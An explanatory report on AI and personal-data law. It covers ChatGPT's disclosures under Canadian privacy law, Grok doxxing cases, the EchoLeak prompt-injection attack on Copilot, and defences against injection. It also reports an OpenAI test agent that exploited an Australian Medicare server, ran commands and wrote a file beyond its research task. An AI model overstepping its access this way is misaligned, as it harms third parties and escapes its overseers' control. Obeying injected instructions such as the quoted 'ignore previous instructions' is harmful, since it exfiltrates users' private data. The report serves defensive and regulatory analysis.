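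The guarantee is weaker if the number appears in more than one record. With ten records, the exponent becomes 20 instead of 2, and the guarantee allows a chance of about 6%, though the real chance may be far lower. VaultGemma's guarantee covers sequences of 1,024 tokens, not people, so it offers little assurance about someone whose details appear all over the web.

Differential privacy also adds noise that hides rare facts along with private ones, and training needs far more computation to compensate. Google found no detectable memorisation in VaultGemma, but the model performed about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier, which few customers would accept in a general assistant.

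Under a cost-benefit test like the one in the Wyndham case, a developer that skipped deduplication would struggle to defend that decision, because the method is well known and does little or no harm to the model. A developer in 2026 would be hard to fault for not training its largest model with differential privacy. The case for differential privacy is stronger when a company fine-tunes a model on something like medical notes, where memorisation is a bigger danger and the company can treat all of one patient's notes as a single record.

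Developers can also mask personal data before training and train models to refuse requests for it, as OpenAI has done with ChatGPT. Masking reduces the personal data a model can memorise. Refusal training changes only the model's output, so it offers little protection once someone else has a copy of the model.

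## Canada's investigation of ChatGPT's disclosures

On May 6, 2026, four Canadian privacy regulators published their findings on how OpenAI trained and ran ChatGPT. They treated personal data in ChatGPT's replies as a disclosure by OpenAI, and found that OpenAI had made such disclosures without the consent the law required. They made no finding on whether OpenAI's security was adequate or whether it should have reported a breach. They disagreed about whether OpenAI had since fixed the problem.

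### How the regulators investigated

In April 2023 Canada's federal privacy regulator began investigating a complaint that OpenAI had collected, used and disclosed someone's personal data without consent. A month later it closed that case and opened a broader one with the regulators of British Columbia, Alberta and Quebec, each applying its own statute. Their report, *Joint investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2026), covers only ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models in use when the investigation began. It doesn't assess later models or how OpenAI's business customers use its models, so it contains no ruling on a deployer like the car-rental company. Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, nonetheless said in a news release from his office that he expected the findings to influence the design of other AI products.

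The investigators interviewed OpenAI employees and collected long written answers from the company's lawyers. From November 2023 to May 2024 they also tested ChatGPT in a laboratory, using it as an ordinary customer would. OpenAI refused to let them examine its systems, citing security, confidentiality and operational reasons, so they depended largely on the company's own account of its training data and safeguards.

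OpenAI disagreed with the findings and said it complied with the laws in most respects. It argued that Canadian law couldn't apply to anything it did before it released ChatGPT in November 2022, because it had no office or staff in Canada. The regulators answered that the company had already used Canadians' data to build ChatGPT.

The regulators rejected OpenAI's further argument that the laws don't cover replies that people generate and use for personal or domestic purposes. They reasoned that this exemption protects individuals, such as someone who keeps an address book, and that OpenAI runs a commercial service. If they had accepted the argument, much of what ChatGPT discloses in ordinary conversation would have fallen outside the law.

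### Replies as disclosures

Guidelines from the federal, British Columbia and Alberta regulators generally require a company to get express consent if the data is sensitive, if people wouldn't reasonably expect the use or disclosure, or if a meaningful risk of significant harm remains. The three regulators applied the first two conditions to ChatGPT's replies. They found that people who aren't public figures wouldn't expect ChatGPT to disclose their data, even if it was already online. Someone who posts a product review or forum comment has no reason to expect a chatbot to repeat it. Often, somebody else posted the person's information. Even public figures might not expect some disclosures.

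This approach doesn't require an intruder, a malfunction or a list of dangerous data. The regulators also didn't have to show that anyone was likely to suffer a substantial injury, as the FTC must in an unfairness case.

OpenAI said in its defence that it had trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to refuse requests for "private or sensitive information", such as home addresses, even if the information was online and the person was well known. It said that in an internal evaluation GPT-3.5 had blocked such information 98% of the time and GPT-4 100% of the time, but it gave the regulators nothing to corroborate these figures. It also argued that private people appear so rarely in the training data that ChatGPT was unlikely to give out their details, and that an internet search would be more likely to find them.

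The three regulators replied that OpenAI's idea of private or sensitive information was much narrower than the legal definition of personal data. OpenAI admitted that it had no measure of whether its models would disclose opinions or rumours about people. Its comparison with search engines was probably its better argument. The regulators declined to comment on how much personal data a search returns, and said only that ChatGPT could also invent plausible falsehoods about people, which concerns accuracy more than disclosure.

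Quebec's regulator reached a similar result for a different reason. It held that OpenAI hadn't documented whether the people in its web data were properly informed, or had consented where necessary, when their data was first collected. OpenAI therefore couldn't show that it was entitled to disclose the data in a reply.

### What a 98% blocking rate proves

Suppose that, without any safeguard, a chatbot would disclose personal data in 1,000 replies. In 100 of them the data is a home address or phone number, and in the other 900 it is an opinion or rumour about somebody. A safeguard that covers only contact details and blocks 98% of them would stop 98 disclosures, less than 10% of the total. A false rumour that someone lost a job for stealing may also do more damage than an old phone number.

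The result also depends on the questions. A model that never memorised a person's address can't reveal it, so a test that counts the missing address as a successful block will make the safeguard look better than it is. A useful test would concentrate on details the model can produce and include attempts to get around the refusals, as Nasr and colleagues did when they made ChatGPT output its training text. The joint report doesn't give the number or wording of the questions in OpenAI's evaluation.

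A model that passes all of 300 randomly chosen tests could still plausibly fail up to about 1% of the time, according to a standard statistical estimate (3 divided by 300). At a million similar requests a month, that rate would mean 10,000 disclosures.

The regulators' own tests are better evidence, although the regulators didn't publish how many questions they asked. When they asked both models the same questions, GPT-4 with web search disclosed more personal data than GPT-3.5, which couldn't search, even though GPT-4 had the perfect blocking score. The extra data may have fallen outside the categories OpenAI tried to block, or OpenAI may have run its evaluation with web search turned off. In either case, the score was a poor guide to how much personal data a user could get.

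### Consent instead of security

The regulators examined OpenAI on seven issues: appropriate purposes, consent, openness, accuracy, individuals' rights over their data, retention and accountability. Canada's federal privacy law, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), also requires companies to have security safeguards appropriate to the sensitivity of the data and to report any breach of those safeguards that creates a real risk of significant harm. The regulators' report contains no finding under either provision.

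The regulators mentioned security mainly in OpenAI's favour. In their discussion of accountability, they acknowledged that the company had security procedures and trained its staff in security and privacy. They faulted it for other things, such as releasing ChatGPT before it knew how accurate the personal data in the replies was. Elsewhere they listed "inadvertent disclosure of private information in model outputs" and "breaches of training data" as separate risks. This suggests they didn't consider disclosure in a reply to be a breach, but it's weak evidence because they never set out to decide the question.

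A lack of consent was easier to prove than inadequate security. The regulators needed to know only that the data came from people who had never agreed to OpenAI's use of it and that ChatGPT could disclose it. They would have had to assess OpenAI's filters and refusal training to judge its security, and they couldn't inspect either.

Consent also suited data from the open web better than security did. Security law protects data from people who aren't entitled to see it, but anyone can read a public forum post. The objection to ChatGPT repeating the post is that its author, or the person it describes, never agreed to that use.

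This choice has drawbacks, though. A finding that a company lacked consent doesn't require it to notify anyone, so a person whose address ChatGPT gave to a stranger may never find out. The finding also gives deployers little guidance on precautions. The rental company can't ask one customer for permission to show their booking to another. It needs to know what identity check is good enough, and the report doesn't address that.

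PIPEDA's definition of a breach would have suited the rental example well because it covers unauthorised disclosure that results from a breach of a company's safeguards "or from a failure to establish those safeguards". A company couldn't avoid the definition by arguing that the lookup tool worked as programmed and no safeguard failed, as the rental company might in California or Europe.

### The safeguards OpenAI described

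An appendix to the joint report lists the measures that OpenAI now uses to limit personal data in its models and their replies. The first is that OpenAI doesn't collect text from some kinds of website, including those with pirated or adult content and those that mainly compile people's personal details. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI didn't exclude social media or websites aimed at children. The regulators recommended that OpenAI stop collecting from sources that contain a lot of personal data, such as social media and discussion forums, but this isn't in OpenAI's list of commitments.

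OpenAI relies instead on masking personal data before training. A tool it developed during the investigation finds names, phone numbers, email addresses, home addresses and social media handles, and hides them from the model. OpenAI says the tool uses context to tell private people from public figures and fictional characters. For example, it would hide a politician's home address but could leave the office address. It doesn't remove opinions about a private person, but it hides the identifiers that link those opinions to the person.

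OpenAI reported that the tool found 98% to 99% of the personal data in a public benchmark, and wrongly flagged other text 3% to 6% of the time. The benchmark consists of artificial text, which is less messy than real web pages, and OpenAI had first fine-tuned the tool on part of the benchmark. OpenAI's training data runs to trillions of words. If it contained a billion details that the tool should hide, missing 1% would leave ten million. Masking a name may also not be enough if the rest of the passage makes it obvious who the person is.

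OpenAI also removes duplicate text, which reduces memorisation. After the main training, it trains the model to refuse requests for private information and to avoid repeating training data. Outside experts and OpenAI's own staff then try to provoke harmful replies, a practice called red-teaming. Red-teaming can reveal a weakness, but it prevents disclosures only if OpenAI acts on the results.

The last safeguard depends on the affected person, who can ask OpenAI to remove their details after finding that ChatGPT gives them out. OpenAI first checks that the information belongs uniquely to that person, for instance through an email address or phone number. If it accepts the request, it adds the verified details, such as the person's name, to a blocklist. Filters then check users' questions and ChatGPT's answers for those details, and OpenAI leaves them out of future training.

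Blocklists help only people who know about the problem, and they usually learn of it after a disclosure. Blocklists may not help someone with a common name, because OpenAI won't act on a request if it can't tell which person the information describes. OpenAI may also refuse requests from public figures, whom it generally defines as people with a Wikipedia page. The regulators said they hadn't obtained enough evidence to judge how well this process works.

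### Why the regulators reached different outcomes

The federal regulator found the complaint well-founded but "conditionally resolved", meaning that OpenAI had broken the law but its new measures and promises should correct the problems. The regulator relied mainly on the masking tool, along with the other safeguards, to address disclosure in replies. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder* likewise describes the reduced use of personal data in training as the most important improvement. The regulator gave specific weight to refusal training when considering consent for the training data, and to blocklists when considering correction and deletion. It also took into account OpenAI's retirement of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and its promise to publish and promote a blog post for Canadians about its privacy practices.

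The federal regulator concluded that OpenAI could rely on implied consent to train its future models on web data, because people now know more about how companies train AI and OpenAI had greatly reduced the risk to them. This is a strange use of consent, because hiding someone's phone number makes a leak less likely but doesn't show that the person agreed to anything. In effect, the regulator applied the test from security law, which is whether OpenAI had taken reasonable precautions, and treated passing it as consent.

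It also had limited evidence for that answer. Its laboratory hadn't tested the newer models, and it relied on OpenAI's descriptions and internal evaluations. OpenAI agreed to send quarterly reports with supporting evidence until it had met all its commitments, the last of which were due in November 2026. One commitment was to test a safeguard that makes ChatGPT refuse to give the names or birth dates of public figures' young relatives, even if a current web page lists them.

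British Columbia and Alberta considered the complaint unresolved because their statutes allow implied consent in fewer circumstances. For implied consent in British Columbia, the purpose must be obvious to a reasonable person, and the individual must voluntarily provide the data to the organisation for that purpose. Otherwise, the organisation must give notice and a fair chance to decline. Alberta's rules are similar. People whose posts OpenAI scraped had not provided their data to OpenAI or received notice, and better filters can't correct this. The two regulators said that OpenAI "cannot obtain" consent for the scraped data used to train its models, although they declined to rule on models they hadn't examined.

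Quebec's regulator accepted OpenAI's improvements on purposes, individual rights and accountability, but left consent and retention unresolved. It wanted OpenAI to check whether people in its web data had been told that others might collect their posts to train AI. It also objected that ChatGPT used people's chats for training unless they opted out, because Quebec law requires a service's privacy settings to default to the most protective level. OpenAI argued that this rule concerned access by outsiders and that training was internal. The regulator answered that the rule was broader, and that training on chats could in some cases disclose their contents to other users.

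In the report, none of the four regulators fined OpenAI or ordered it to change anything. The federal regulator can only make recommendations, but its provincial counterparts can issue orders, and Quebec reserved the right to do so.

### Addresses that are online but not "publicly available"

Canadian privacy laws allow companies to use "publicly available" information without consent, but regulations define the term narrowly. British Columbia's definition covers sources such as directories and registries, and doesn't list social media or search engines. Alberta's applies only if it's reasonable to assume that the person provided the information. A company may therefore need consent to use a home address that is easy to find online. Courts in three provinces are considering the scope of such exceptions in cases about Clearview AI, a facial recognition company. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner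 of Canada and its partners expect that much of OpenAI's training data will fall outside the exceptions whatever the courts decide.

OpenAI pointed to one of those cases, in which an Alberta judge held that people who post without privacy settings expect search engines to index their posts. The regulators agreed that these people expect less privacy but did not accept that they expect none. They noted that people can edit or delete a social media profile but lose that control once a company has scraped it.

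xAI's chatbot Grok shows what can happen when a chatbot seldom refuses requests for personal data. In December 2025 Harrison Dupré reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People* that the free version gave out private people's current addresses with very little prompting, sometimes just a name followed by the word "address". According to Sherman's *Dear Chatbots* (2026), the testers tried 33 people who weren't public figures, and Grok gave correct, current home addresses for at least ten. A chatbot that blocked 98% of such requests would be expected to give out fewer than one. The sample is small and journalists chose it, so it doesn't establish Grok's overall rate of disclosure. The OECD's *Grok AI Chatbot Exposes Sensitive Personal Data of Individuals* (2025) adds that Grok disclosed phone numbers and email addresses.

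Days earlier, Grok had apparently posted a celebrity's home address on X, Wilkins reported in *Grok Appears to Have Doxxed Dave Portnoy's Home Address*. Fame doesn't make it fair to disclose someone's home address, and OpenAI's masking tool is supposed to hide celebrities' addresses too.

A chatbot can also give out a private phone number when nobody asked for one. In June 2025, a WhatsApp user in Britain asked Meta's assistant for a train company's contact details and received a private individual's number, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* (2025). A safeguard that refuses requests for people's private details might not catch this, because the user asked for a company's number. If the assistant took the number from a web page, the consent question is the same as for ChatGPT, but if it made up a number that happened to be someone's,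 the issue is accuracy.

More cases followed in 2026. Guo's *AI chatbots like Google Gemini are exposing people's real phone numbers* described a man whose private number Google's Gemini had offered as a "person to contact". In May, the month of the Canadian report, ChatGPT gave a journalist their own former address and phone number, according to Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (2026). A single case like this shows that contact details can still get past the newer safeguards, but not how often.

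Gizmodo's writer pointed out that phone books once delivered the same information to every home and nobody minded. The comparison is a good one because the federal regulation treats a phone directory as publicly available only if subscribers can refuse to be listed. Chatbots don't offer people that choice in advance. OpenAI's blocklist comes closest, but a person has to ask each company separately to be blocked.

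Masking the training data also doesn't stop a chatbot from disclosing an address it finds through a live web search. In that case, refusal training and output filters are the main protection. The Canadian regulators still welcomed ChatGPT's web search because it lets users check facts against sources.

If a disclosure counts as a breach only when the company meant to keep the data from the recipient, careless developers have an advantage. OpenAI trains its models to withhold home addresses, so a regulator could treat a reply that includes one as a security failure. A developer that set no such limit could argue more persuasively that it need not notify anyone, because its chatbot gave out the address as designed. That argument is harder to make under PIPEDA's broader definition of a breach.

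## EchoLeak and assistants connected to private files

A public chatbot can give out what it memorised in training or finds on the web. An assistant that a company connects to its staff's email and documents can disclose much more, and an outsider may be able to trigger the disclosure. In 2025 researchers showed that an incoming email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook and other Office programs, send out its user's private data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, known as EchoLeak, and said customers were unaffected. But nobody has a complete fix for prompt injection, the weakness behind EchoLeak, so it's unclear how much protection the law can reasonably demand.

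### How a workplace assistant uses private files

Suppose the car-rental company gives its staff an assistant like Copilot, and an employee asks what the company agreed with an airport about late returns. Like customer-service assistants, this one uses retrieval-augmented generation, but it runs with the employee's permissions. The software searches only the emails, documents and chats that the employee's account can open, so it skips the payroll folder if the employee can't open it. If the assistant can take actions, such as sending a message, the software carries them out under the employee's account.

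That control depends on the permissions being set correctly. If someone left a salary list open to the whole company, an employee might never have come across it, but an assistant can find it in seconds.

Permissions also don't depend on who wrote a text. An employee is entitled to read an email from a stranger in their inbox, so the software may put it into the prompt beside the company's own documents.

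### How EchoLeak worked and how Microsoft fixed it

Aim Security, a startup, found the EchoLeak attack after spending about three months working out how Copilot operates. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) describes the attack in general terms. The attacker sends an innocent-looking email that contains hidden instructions for Copilot. Copilot reads the email, follows the instructions, collects sensitive data from the user's files, and then hides where the instructions came from. The user doesn't have to click on anything, and Aim called it the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent.

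Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while it scored 7.5 (high) in the US government's vulnerability database. According to GCVE's copy of the official record, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), both scores are based on the judgment that the attack was easy, needed no account and could seriously harm confidentiality. Microsoft's score is higher because the company thought the damage could spread beyond the faulty component and that an attacker might also alter some data.

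Aim discovered the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft, which tried a fix in April and found further problems in May. Microsoft completed the repair on its own servers that month, according to Information Security Buzz. Aim published its findings on June 11. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, put the total time at five months and called that "on the (very) high side". He said it was partly because Microsoft had to find the right teams and teach them about a new kind of flaw.

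Microsoft said it had fixed the flaw "before our customers were impacted". SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reported that Microsoft also said nobody had exploited the flaw outside research. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation either, but its entry adds little evidence because it was made only three days after the flaw became public. Microsoft runs the servers, so it is in the best position to know whether anyone exploited the flaw. Its customers would have had trouble checking, because the attack hid its source.

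If Microsoft is right, nobody acquired any data, so nobody had to be notified. If a criminal had used the flaw to take driver's licence numbers, the case for notification would have been much easier to make than in variant B of the rental example, because tricking the system into releasing data is plainly unauthorised acquisition. Any serious dispute would have been about whether the security was reasonable.

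### Why prompt injection has no equivalent of the SQL fix

Guess and Petco exposed card numbers through SQL injection, in which a database runs a visitor's text as a command. The standard defence is a parameterised query. The website sends the database a command with a gap, and sends the visitor's text separately to fill it. The database treats that text as a value to search for, whatever it contains, so rewording it doesn't help the attacker.

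A language model does not separate instructions from data. The software combines the company's instructions, the employee's question and the stranger's email into one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts the next token from all of it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains how this differs from SQL injection. In one example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides text in a CV that tells the model to approve it. A developer can tell the model that the CV is only data, but that warning is also text, which the model may not follow.

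David C concluded that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection as completely as they can prevent SQL injection. SQL injection did serious harm even though a fix existed. Researchers described it in the 1990s, but attacks did not peak until around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on SQL without protecting themselves. Better default settings eventually made the attacks rare. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies add language models to most of their software.

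Gruss is more hopeful about a redesign. A future model might distinguish instructions from data more reliably, or the software around it might keep the two separate. If either approach works well and becomes cheap, a company that ignores it will look much more like Petco. For now, a deployer can truthfully say that no such defence exists for the injection itself.

### Reasonable precautions against a risk that remains

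A deployer would struggle to argue that prompt injection was unforeseeable. The term dates from 2022, and OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, ranks it first among risks to language model applications. EchoLeak's public record has carried a critical rating since June 2025, and Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI security, had already seen related attacks on a dozen products. A company that connects an assistant to its files in late 2026 has had about four years of public warnings, nearly as many as Guess had.

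The better defence is that even the most careful company remains vulnerable. The Court of Justice's ruling on the hack of Bulgaria's tax agency supports it, and the American cost-benefit test doesn't require a precaution that isn't available.

But the company still chooses which files the assistant can read, whether it reads strangers' emails, and what it can do without a person's approval. These choices determine how much damage a successful injection can do. David C advises companies to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack, and says that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it "may not be a good use case for LLMs".

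The rental company can apply the cost-benefit test to that choice, illustrated here with invented figures. An assistant that reads customers' emails and can search every booking saves the company $200,000 a year in staff time. If the assistant can open only the sender's bookings, staff must handle some requests, and the saving falls to $180,000. A successful attack on the unrestricted assistant would expose 500,000 customers and do $50 of harm to each, or $25 million in total. The chance of such an attack is 1% a year.

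Expected harm = 1% × $25,000,000 = $250,000 a year

The expected harm from the unrestricted assistant exceeds what it saves. The restriction costs $20,000 and removes nearly all of that harm. It would be worthwhile even if the chance of an attack were only 0.1%, because the expected harm would then be $25,000. The company could justify leaving the assistant unrestricted only if it believed the chance was below 0.08%.

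The company can easily count how many customers' records the assistant can reach, though no one can measure the chance of an attack that precisely. A regulator could therefore judge the company's decision fairly well without knowing how often prompt injection succeeds.

### HTC America and borrowed permissions

The FTC's closest precedent is probably its case against the phone maker HTC. HTC's phones ran Android, which required an app to get the user's permission before it used sensitive functions such as the microphone. HTC added its own voice recorder, which already had access to the microphone. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of HTC America Inc* (2013), the recorder didn't check whether other apps had permission to use the microphone before recording for them, so any app on the phone could record through it without asking the user.

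The FTC called this "permission re-delegation". Other HTC apps had the same weakness and could reveal the phone's location or send text messages for an app without permission to do either. About 18.3 million phones had these flaws.

Security engineers call a program like HTC's recorder a confused deputy, because it has authority that the requester lacks and uses it on the requester's behalf. Copilot was also a confused deputy in EchoLeak. It had the employee's permission to read private files, and someone without that permission sent an email that got Copilot to use it for the sender's benefit.

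In HTC, the FTC alleged that the flaws put consumers at risk, without alleging that anyone had exploited them. It pointed to existing Android malware that recorded phone calls, tracked people's locations and sent texts to expensive numbers. On that approach, a company can be liable for a flaw like EchoLeak before anyone steals data. But HTC settled, so no judge ruled on whether the risk alone was enough.

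The case also suggests that a deployer can't simply blame the developer of its model. Google had built the permission system, but the FTC accused HTC over the software HTC added to it. Likewise, a rental company that uses another company's model but writes its own connection to the booking database is responsible for that connection. It would have a better defence for a flaw like EchoLeak, which was inside Microsoft's service, where customers couldn't repair it.

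The FTC faulted HTC's procedures as well as its code. It alleged that the company hadn't tested its phones for vulnerabilities, had given its engineers too little security guidance, and had delayed repairs because it had no process for handling reports from outside researchers. Microsoft had such a process, and Aim used it to report EchoLeak. A company with a customer chatbot needs one too, so that customers can report receiving somebody else's booking.

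The comparison is weaker for the remedy. The FTC said HTC could have fixed its apps with "a few lines of permission check code", which Android's guides for manufacturers and developers described. That check works because Android can identify the app making the request. When a model requests a file, the software can't reliably identify which sentence in the prompt led to the request.

A deployer can get a similar result by limiting the assistant's privileges according to whose text it is reading. David C recommends that a model have no more privileges than the person whose text it is handling, a rule that came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. While reading a customer's email, the rental company's assistant could open only that customer's bookings. If the company has verified who the customer is, the rule would also stop the assistant from confusing two customers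 with the same name.

HTC had to patch the vulnerabilities, set up a security programme and undergo independent assessments every other year for 20 years, according to E-Commerce Times. By the time the settlement was announced, the company and the phone networks were already sending patches to customers' phones, the FTC said. The FTC couldn't order a deployer to patch prompt injection out of a model, but it could order permission checks that limit what an injected instruction can do. An order naming those checks would also be more specific than the one the court struck down in LabMD.

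### How well the safeguards work

Written instructions to the model are the cheapest safeguard and one of the weakest. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, even the best model often failed to decline requests for confidential data despite such instructions. Newer models may do better, but an injected instruction ends up in the same prompt as the company's own, so the company can't be sure which one the model will follow.

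Other defences try to detect an attack, train the model to resist it, or mark outside text so that the model treats it as data. Developers often report excellent results, but usually from tests against a fixed set of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and other colleagues attacked 12 published defences, adapting their methods to each one. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although attack success rates had been near zero in the original tests of most of the 12. One of the 12 was a marking technique from Microsoft that had done very well in the company's own tests.

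David C still considers marking worthwhile because it makes an attack harder. In the NCSC post, he is more sceptical of filters that block known phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker can reword them in endless ways. He also warns companies about any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

A percentage means something different when an attacker can keep trying. Suppose a filter blocks 95% of malicious emails, and each new wording has the same independent chance of getting through. The chance that at least one of 20 emails succeeds is:

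1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

With 60 emails, the chance rises to about 95%. By contrast, a safeguard that catches 95% of accidental mix-ups between customers prevents about 95% of the resulting disclosures, because nobody is searching for the cases it misses.

A filter can still give the company time to notice an attack. David C expects that attackers will usually have to refine their attempts, and that failed requests to tools could reveal them early. The company has to log those requests and have someone review them, so a filter is much less useful without monitoring.

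Permission checks outside the model, like the street check in the simulation by Zhao and colleagues, don't depend on how the model interprets the text, so they guard against injection as well as accidental mix-ups. A malicious email can't cause the assistant to open another customer's record if the software blocks that access.

More ambitious designs separate trusted text from untrusted text. In a system that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, one model sees only the user's request and writes a plan. Another model reads the outside text but can't use any tools. Ordinary software carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks transfers that the company's rules forbid. The system completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. That loss may be acceptable when an assistant handles medical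 records but annoying when it runs office errands. The company also has to write the rules, and the system won't block a transfer that they don't forbid.

Limiting which files an assistant can access may be the most cost-effective safeguard. Willison points out that this kind of theft requires private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out, all at once. Removing any one of them prevents it. Keeping an assistant that reads strangers' emails away from most private files is more dependable than trying to block the way out. According to Gruss, Microsoft had tried to block the attack at several points and failed.

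Without logs, a company may never learn whose data got out or whom to notify, though logging doesn't prevent the disclosure itself. David C suggests that companies may need to record all of a model's inputs and outputs, as well as its tool use. That creates another store of personal data, which the company has to protect and eventually delete. The FTC has repeatedly faulted companies for keeping data longer than they needed it, and an archive of every conversation could draw the same criticism.

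Based on this evidence, a regulator could reasonably expect the following from a company that connects an assistant to personal data in late 2026:

| Safeguard | Cost to the deployer | Reasonable to expect? |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model | Almost nothing | Yes, but never as the main protection |
| Marking outside text | Low | Yes, with the same limit |
| Filters | Fees, and some legitimate messages blocked | Probably, if the assistant reads strangers' text |
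| Permission checks outside the model | Some programming | Yes |
| Narrower access | Staff time and some convenience | Yes |
| Logging and review | Storage, staff time and careful deletion | Yes |
| Separate handling of trusted and untrusted text | New software, detailed rules and some failed tasks | Only for the most sensitive uses |

Permission checks, narrower access and logging are easy to demand because they're much older than language models. Complaints in the Atlantic Council review already cover poor monitoring and excessive access to data, so the FTC would only have to argue that the same precautions apply when an assistant uses the data.

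The NCSC post is advice, so ignoring it doesn't break any law. Its recommendations align with a published AI security standard from ETSI, a European standards body. But a regulator could cite either document as evidence of what companies should have known, much as the FTC used Android's guides against HTC.

A small company that buys a finished assistant can't redesign it, but the company can correct its file permissions before turning the assistant on, choose which folders to connect, and ask the vendor what the logs record. If the vendor offers no way to keep the assistant away from customer records, the company can buy a different assistant.

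### An OpenAI agent in Australian government systems

In June 2026 an AI agent took data from an organisation that had not agreed to work with it. OpenAI was testing the internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending in Australia. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. On June 19, Australian time, it got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

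OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through its public interface, without an account or password. The model read parts of internal program files and settings, got a list of files and wrote a small test file to the server. The method seems closely related to the attacks on Guess and Petco.

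The agent obtained non-public statistics and internal file names, according to Human Resources Director's *AI data breach exposes gaps in Australia's government cyber defences* (2026). The statistics were totals, not records about individuals. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records or other personal information, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there was a "clear indication" that it hadn't obtained personal details.

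The government was angrier about the delay. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12, after a review that covered billions of test and training runs. It didn't tell Services Australia until September 10, when it emailed an inbox for tips from the public. Staff there noticed the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office didn't hear about it for nine days. PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* called the timeliness and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government's procedures were designed for malicious attacks and weren't suited to this kind of incident.

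### How the law treats a model that takes data

Criminal law usually requires that a person intended the act, and in the Australian incident there may be no such person. Australia's Criminal Code prohibits unauthorised access to restricted data and unauthorised changes to data in a computer. The law firm Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access* explains that prosecutors must prove, among other things, that a person intended the access or change. The firm was discussing incidents reported by OpenAI and Anthropic in July 2026, in which their models broke into other organisations' systems, but the Australian incident raises the same difficulty. OpenAI said of the Australian case that its models "took actions we did not intend". If that's true, the agent's persistence doesn't prove the human intent that the offence requires.

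An individual could sue under Australia's new right of action for serious invasions of privacy, but would need evidence of what the company did and that it was at least reckless. Sparke Helmore thinks an ordinary person might not be able to get such evidence. Nobody has an obvious claim over the Medicare incident, since the agent doesn't appear to have obtained personal data.

Breach notification laws aren't a good fit either. They mainly bind the organisation that holds the data and the vendors that handle it for that organisation, and OpenAI was neither. They also protect only personal data. Hall (2026), in *Transparency, accountability and data protection*, argues that a similar incident in Britain might fall below the reporting threshold because it arguably caused no harm or distress. More simply, if no personal data was involved, there would be no personal data breach to report. OpenAI's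 delay may therefore have broken no notification law, even though the government had good reason to want to know that its server was open to attack.

In the United States, Section 5 of the FTC Act could apply to a company whose agent took consumers' data, because the FTC doesn't have to prove that an unfair practice was intentional. It would still have to show actual or likely injury to consumers, which would be much easier if the agent took a file of patients' records than if it took a set of aggregate statistics.

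On November 10 the Australian government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, one of which is to consider compulsory, time-limited reporting of AI safety incidents. Another, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is to explore a "failure to prevent" offence for a company whose model does harm after the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Bot Mutiny also cites a Guardian report that OpenAI won't face criminal penalties over the June incident.

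The proposed offence would avoid the problem of intent by focusing on what the company did before the agent acted. A court would have to decide which steps were reasonable for a model whose behaviour its developer can't fully predict. For the Medicare incident, it might ask why OpenAI gave an agent without the usual safeguards access to the open internet, and why nobody noticed for almost two months what the agent had done there.

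## Whether enforcement changes what deployers do

Enforcement probably makes companies somewhat more careful with personal data, but the measured effects are small and come from studies of identity theft, not chatbots. Regulators can demand a lot from a company once they know about a failure, but they may never hear about a chatbot that shows one customer another customer's record.

### Orders that last for decades

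The FTC reached one of its more demanding settlements with Drizly, an online alcohol marketplace, after a hacker took data on 2.5 million customers in 2020. The order, *In the Matter of Drizly, LLC*, requires an independent assessor to examine the company's security programme after its first 180 days and then every two years for 20 years. The assessor has to identify the evidence behind each finding, can't rely mainly on managers' assurances, and can't claim attorney-client privilege to withhold its documents from the FTC.

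The order protects names and home addresses even without a licence number, so similar terms would cover both variants of the car-rental example. But Drizly had to reassess its risks within 30 days of an incident only if the law required it to report the incident to a government body. One wrong booking seldom meets that condition in the United States, so a rental company under the same order could wait until its next annual assessment.

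The FTC also bound Drizly's chief executive, James Cory Rellas, alleging that he had hired senior executives for areas such as finance, marketing and human resources, but nobody senior to take charge of security. According to the FTC, for ten years Rellas must make sure that a business has a security programme if it collects data from more than 25,000 people and he is its majority owner, its chief executive or a senior officer responsible for security. Uber, which had bought Drizly in 2021, closed it in 2024, but Rellas's obligation continues until 2033. The Atlantic Council lists five settlements that named executives, all on the ground that they controlled or took part in their companies' security practices.

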